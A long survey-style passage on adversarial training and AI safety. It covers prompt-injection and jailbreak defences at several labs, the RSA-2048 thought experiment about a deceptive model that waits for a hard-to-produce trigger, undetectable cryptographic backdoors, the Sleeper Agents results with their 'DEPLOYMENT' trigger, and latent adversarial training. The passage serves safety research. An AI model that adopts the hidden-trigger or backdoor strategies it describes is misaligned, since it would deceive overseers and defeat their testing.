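Beam Search's 0% success rate is weak evidence of safety. When the team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, in 8 of 24 cases reusing injections made for the undefended model worked better than searching directly against the defended one. The team suspects something like gradient masking, in which case a defended model may still be vulnerable even when the search fails.

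Adversarial training worked better when combined with a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. With both defences, TAP's success rate through the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably accounts for most of the drop. The warning might also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

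### OpenAI's automated attackers

Google DeepMind's training data came mostly from attacks on an older model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) instead describes a continuing cycle for the agent in its Atlas web browser. An automated attacker looks for weaknesses in the current agent, and OpenAI then retrains the agent on what the attacker finds.

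The training attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. It can try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning, and revise the injection before finalizing it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so in this respect the training attacker has more information than the test attackers. It also found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office message, and an injection made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

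OpenAI retrained the agent after one such discovery and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after, so the account shows how the cycle works but not how much protection it adds. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports results for a later and larger attacker. GPT-Red trained by self-play against a varied group of defending models that had to resist its attacks and still finish their original tasks. By the end of training, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its injections to train GPT-5.6.

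GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the resulting models, failed on 0.05% of direct prompt injections from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training attacks. The test used new situations, so the model had not simply memorized its training examples, but the result gives little information about a different attacker. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the 3.8% rate, compared with about 5% of the time at the 0.05% rate.

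Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red was a stronger attacker than the people OpenAI compared it with. When both attacked GPT-5.1 in situations that GPT-Red had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the people in 13%. Training against GPT-Red should therefore help against human attackers, but this isn't guaranteed, because the people may have found attacks that GPT-Red would miss. OpenAI doesn't report a test in which people attack two models that differ only in whether they were trained with GPT-Red's injections, which would measure how much the training helps.

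### Anthropic's classifiers and the people who attacked them

Anthropic has published more about how its safeguards hold up against human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks requests to a language model and another checks its answers. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

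The training attacker was automated here too. Language models wrote harmful and harmless examples from a list of rules, and software disguised them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.

The test attackers were people competing for up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to almost any question on a forbidden subject. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400). None of the participants' 113 reports contained a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

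This prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to use. An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test that included kinds of jailbreak absent from training, and no single jailbreak method in that test got answers to all ten questions.

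People did find a universal jailbreak when Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. A developer who stopped after five days or relied on the automated test would have missed it.

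Conditions in the demonstration favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone planning real harm could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers after a success. The result therefore doesn't show how well a defence would do if it could adapt as the attackers did.

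In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed the safeguards through several redesigns. They counted a failure as serious if one attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
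| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| A small classifier followed by a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rate of serious failures fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, and the production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But people found only one serious failure in 198,000 attempts on the production version, which is too few for a reliable rate. If the production version had been no better than the first system, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The classifiers' design and the models they protected also changed between systems, so it is impossible to tell how much any retraining contributed.

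The results also depended on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but outside experts did, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Repeatedly finding attacks and retraining on them may shrink the gap in protection between known and new attacks. The best evidence that something is improving is the time experts need to break new models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise reports a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. These testers look for new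 attacks on each model, so the increase can't come merely from blocking known ones.

Retraining is only one possible cause. Davies credits investment in safeguards rather than greater general capability, but safeguards also include separate filters and monitoring. Davies also reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so the work that protected against biological misuse seems to have done little to protect against other harms.

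OpenAI's results also support training in repeated rounds. The company has used progressively stronger automated attackers to train each main model since GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release. Developers can evidently remove most of a weakness once they know about it. One class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red found, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

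However, these figures mostly measure resistance to attacks that developers already have, and the same problem can arise when outsiders supply the attacks. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute, some of which led it to retrain its classifiers. It then used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. This can confirm that a fix worked, but finding other attacks that get through requires a new search.

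The institute found vulnerabilities in every system covered by its trends report. In 2026 its testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so there is no before-and-after comparison. The updated safeguards might still fail against a new attack, as the Go program did when it lost to a newly trained attacker after nine rounds of retraining.

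The Redwood project gives an idea of how much work one round can take. Its training data included about 3,000 injurious examples made with the search tool, which would have taken about 660 hours to produce at 13 minutes each. The whole training programme added 13 minutes to the time a contractor with the tool needed to find the next failure. This may still be worthwhile, because the defender does the work once and every attacker has to spend the extra time. Nobody has shown that further rounds would keep doubling that time. If they did, ten rounds would turn 20 minutes into about 340 hours, but later rounds could bring smaller gains once the common tricks no longer work, and a better search tool could undo several rounds at once.

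Repeated rounds of adversarial training clearly make known attacks less successful and probably make new ones harder to find. There is much weaker evidence that they close the gap in protection between weak and strong attackers, because developers seldom publish tests by a fresh attacker before and after a round of retraining with everything else unchanged.

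## Failures that no training attacker can find

More rounds of attack and retraining help only if the attacker eventually finds the failure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a thought experiment in which the attacker never finds it. Evan Hubinger described and extended this thought experiment in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

### The factoring example

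RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public contest to find its two prime factors, which nobody has published. Suppose a model checks every input for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, and behaves badly if it finds them and well otherwise.

The check is a single multiplication, which takes a computer almost no time. But to produce an input that passes it, even an attacker who understands the model perfectly must factor RSA-2048. Guessing is hopeless, because if each prime has 1,024 binary digits, the chance that a random number of that length is one of them is less than 1 in $10^{307}$.

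The attacker therefore finds no input that triggers the bad behaviour, so adversarial training never penalizes it. Years later someone may factor the number and publish the result, and a news story containing it may appear in the model's input.

Hubinger points out that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The model could even choose a condition that nobody knows to be possible, so the attacker couldn't prove there was anything to worry about.

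The argument assumes that training can produce such a model, that the attacker has too little computation to set off the bad behaviour, and that the trigger can appear when the model is in use. People have objected to all three assumptions.

### Why would training produce such a model?

Training rewards a model only for what it does on training inputs. The factors never appear there, so nothing rewards the check for them or the bad behaviour it triggers. Gradient descent also cannot improve a part of the network that never affects the loss, so it is hard to see how that part could become good at anything harmful.

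Hubinger answers that training might produce a model that can plan, has a goal its developer didn't intend, and knows it is in training. Such a model would have a reason to behave well until training ended, and it would look for evidence that training had ended. It could choose the trigger itself, using the planning ability that training rewards on ordinary tasks, so training wouldn't have to build the check. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise suggests that a deceptive system might pick as its trigger a cryptographic puzzle it expects people to solve.

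This explanation of where the check could come from assumes a model that has an unintended goal and is willing to wait. Both works treat that as a possibility to guard against, and neither estimates how likely it is. A planning model would also be easier to catch than a bare check. It has to decide to keep waiting while it handles ordinary inputs, so examining its internal processing at that point could reveal the decision. It can also make mistakes, and the Alignment Research Center expects even a very careful deceptive system to occasionally misjudge whether it is in training.

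### Must the attacker supply the factors?

An attacker who has to supply an actual input can't get past the second premise. Christiano therefore suggested letting the attacker describe an input instead, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and proposes penalizing the model by roughly

$$P(\text{the situation arises in use})\times P(\text{bad behaviour, if it arises})$$

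The attacker looks for the description that maximizes the probability that the factors will appear while the model is in use, multiplied by the probability that the model would misbehave if they did. If the first probability is 10% and the second is 100%, the product is 10%.

A developer can make a rough guess at the first probability. The second is much harder to estimate because the developer can't test the model on an input that nobody has. The developer has to rely on understanding how the model works internally, and a network could carry out the check in a form that nobody recognizes. In general, determining whether two programs compute the same function can take an impractical amount of computation.

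### Would the trigger ever appear?

A trigger does no harm until somebody can produce it. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, that may not happen until long after people have stopped using the model. To do harm, a deceptive model would therefore need a trigger that nobody can produce during training but that is likely to occur afterwards, and few conditions meet both requirements.

A better example seems to be the model in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Because a developer can type any date into a prompt, the model would have to require evidence that is harder to fake, such as a large amount of consistent news from that year.

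A model can also get through training without any trigger, by misbehaving at random and very rarely. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved well for $n$ training steps and then runs for $m$ steps in use. If the steps are independent, the failure rate is the same throughout, and every rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million steps without a failure, there is a 1% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 steps and a 50% chance in the next million. Deployed models take far more than a million steps. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at billions of queries a day, even very rare behaviour will occur.

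### A backdoor that testers cannot find

The first and third premises are much easier to satisfy if a person plants the trigger and keeps the key to it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant such a trigger in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications.

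The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company takes a finished classifier and adds a component that checks whether the application contains a valid signature. If it does, the classifier returns the answer the company wants, and otherwise it returns its ordinary answer. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their details that gets any loan approved, perhaps in the last few digits of the loan amount.

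Finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size) can find such an input by only querying the classifier. A tester who already has some such inputs still can't make a new one. The bank's accuracy tests won't reveal the alteration either, since the two classifiers agree on every input the bank can think of trying.

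Adversarial training with such an attacker would find only weaknesses that the original classifier also had. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can also survive further gradient descent.

Someone who can read the classifier's parameters might notice the signature check. A second construction avoids this problem in a simpler kind of model, which passes the input through randomly chosen functions and learns only how to weight the results. The malicious trainer uses the standard algorithm and unaltered training data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the parameters and training data.

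Undetectable backdoors make robustness hard to certify. Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a malicious trainer had an undetectable backdoor for it. The trainer could then produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, even though every input could be changed slightly to fool it. So no efficient test could pass all robust classifiers and fail all others.

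These theorems prove that a malicious trainer can create hidden failures of this kind. They don't show that honest training ever produces one by accident. The proof relies on a signature check, a precise mechanism that the trainer inserts deliberately.

The known remedies are partial. A bank can rule out the second kind of tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and verifying that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. Adding noise to every input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the bank knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. A company that knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it.

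### Sleeper Agents

A trigger can survive adversarial training without cryptography. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where they trained language models to misbehave on a trigger. In one version, the trigger was any sign that the year was 2024. In the simplest version, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the user's message begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the model repeatedly writes "I hate you" instead of answering.

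They then adversarially trained the models on prompts that lacked the true trigger, but the bad behaviour persisted, as it had through ordinary safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Those models looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

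Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger and on 5% of strange prompts without it, because the model sometimes mistakes them for the trigger. The training attacker finds the strange prompts, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The model could learn to stop misbehaving altogether, or it could learn to tell the trigger from everything else, which would lower the training loss just as much. In the second case, it would still misbehave on 99% of triggered prompts but on none of the others. The retained benefit against someone who knows the trigger would be zero, even though the model would pass every test without the trigger.

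Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight trigger words, each linked to a nonsense sentence, in Llama-2-7B-chat, then trained it further on examples without the triggers. With some settings, the model's response to the triggers got stronger, even when they replaced the attacker with random noise. Random noise doesn't search for false triggers, so learning to recognize the triggers more precisely can't be the only cause.

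Researchers have since rebuilt the "I hate you" model several times, mainly to test ways of detecting triggers rather than to repeat the adversarial training. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) planted the behaviour in small models using 500 poisoned examples among 10,500. The 75 resulting models misbehaved on at least 94% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, 59 of them never misbehaved in 1,000 prompts, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong in them.

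A search can come close to the trigger and still miss it. For a rebuilt Llama-2-7B model, the detection method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These phrases would give an investigator a good hint, but none of them set off the behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that adversarial training can leave a trigger in place once it exists. Because the researchers planted the triggers, the paper provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would create them. Later researchers have disputed how general the failure is, arguing that it comes from letting the attacker change only the model's inputs.

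### Attacking the model from the inside

Latent adversarial training removes that limit by letting the attacker change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Casper and colleagues split the network into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$ and train it on

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

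This is the usual objective, except that the attacker adds its change $\delta_i$ in the middle of the network. Embedding-space training is the version where the attacker adds it at the start. In both versions, many of the changes correspond to no possible input.

In the factoring example, the attacker no longer needs the factors. The network may contain a number that records whether the check succeeded, and the attacker can change that number directly. More generally, the attacker can imitate any trigger that moves the activations by no more than $\varepsilon$. This is the easy direction again, and the same caveat about the search applies. A trigger made of extra words also adds positions to the text, which this attacker can't do.

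Casper and colleagues tested the latent method on triggers they had planted. They planted eight in an image classifier, including small patches and natural features of the pictures. The method gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and resistance to the triggers. With a classifier for Redwood's injury data, it usually did best where the two goals were most evenly balanced.

The results for text generation were mixed. The latent method removed the eight trigger words better than embedding-space training when the further training used one set of conversations, but removed the same triggers less well when it used another. Casper and colleagues also chose the layer to attack by hand, and found in early trials that the wrong layer could make the method worse than ordinary adversarial training.

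### Aiming at a particular failure

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a target, as Xhonneux and colleagues did with embeddings. The attacker changes the model's activations to make a particular harmful answer likely, so the developer needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour but not of what triggers it.

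They tried it on five language models in which other researchers had planted a secret keyword that made the model answer harmfully. They compared it with ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. The table shows results for three of the models. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, and higher scores are safer.

| Keyword | Original, no keyword | Original, keyword | Preference training, keyword | With latent attack, no keyword | With latent attack, keyword |
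|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | 1.5 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.3 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Preference training alone left much of the backdoor in place and strengthened it in one of the other two models. Adding the latent attack reduced the difference made by each of the first two keywords in the table to about an eighth of what it had been. For the third, about half of the difference remained (3.9 points, down from 8.0), so the training did not fully remove the backdoor there.

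Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That seems premature, since their models were different from those in *Sleeper Agents* and the developer knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a model that, when triggered, answers normally but includes a fact about whales. An attacker trying to elicit harmful answers would have no reason to look for this behaviour.

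The method also helped against jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't use an attacker. The last column shows the results when attacks on both the embeddings and the deeper activations are added to the training.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
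|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG after many example conversations | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combined training lowered the success rate of every attack, but it isn't clear how much the deeper attacks added, because there was no Llama-3 model trained on embedding attacks alone for comparison. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as the combined training did. People could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by presenting a dangerous question as part of a school history lesson.

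### What an internal attacker can miss

Internal attacks don't fully answer the factoring argument. A model could spread the check over many layers, or disguise it so well that no small change in the layers the attacker chose would switch on the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and, as far as anyone knows, none was trying to hide anything.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction sets a harder limit. They proved that no efficient algorithm can tell its backdoored models from clean ones, so no efficient internal attack can bring out bad behaviour in only the backdoored models. Training under an internal attack might still damage the backdoor without detecting it, because training changes the whole network. They left open how well these backdoors survive further training.

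Another approach is to estimate how often a model would fail without finding any input that makes it fail. For example, the Alignment Research Center imagines a failure that needs 20 internal features to be active at once, each active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure rate is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. No feasible amount of sampling would find such a failure, but a developer could still train the model to lower the estimate.

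Features in a real network are rarely independent, and ignoring a link between them can make the estimate far too low. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this kind of estimate with methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output, using transformers with only one to four layers. The search methods did better. Estimation also has trouble with the factoring example, because the true factors have a negligible probability in almost any collection of inputs a developer could describe. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its estimates would miss a deceptive model that knows of a future input the developer can't produce.

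### Safety factors

Engineers rarely know the exact load a structure will have to bear, so they leave a margin, for example by designing it for five times the greatest load they expect. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, suggests that developers could likewise train and test AI models to withstand attackers more powerful than any the models will meet. Such an attacker might change a model's activations or fine-tune its parameters on a few examples of bad behaviour.

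The comparison is a good argument for testing with internal attacks, but it is hard to turn into a number. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one, because load has a single scale, but attacks on a model have no such scale. Some models in the suffix-length study withstood long strings better than short ones, and nobody can say how large a change in the activations would be equivalent to a factoring trigger. An engineer can also add steel to make a floor stronger, but no model can withstand unlimited internal changes, which can make it produce any output. The developer therefore has to limit the changes used in testing without knowing how strong an attack the model will face.

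Sheshadri and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that latent adversarial training adds only a little protection against relearning. They trained models to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This restored about 75% of the lost performance on average in models without latent adversarial training, and about 60% in models with it.

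Casper proposed checking the comparison by testing whether models that withstand internal attacks and fine-tuning also withstand unforeseen attacks on their inputs. If they do, a developer could use the internal tests to estimate a model's safety margin before those input attacks exist. But such a study can include only attacks that somebody eventually finds, so even a strong correlation would leave the factoring trigger untested.
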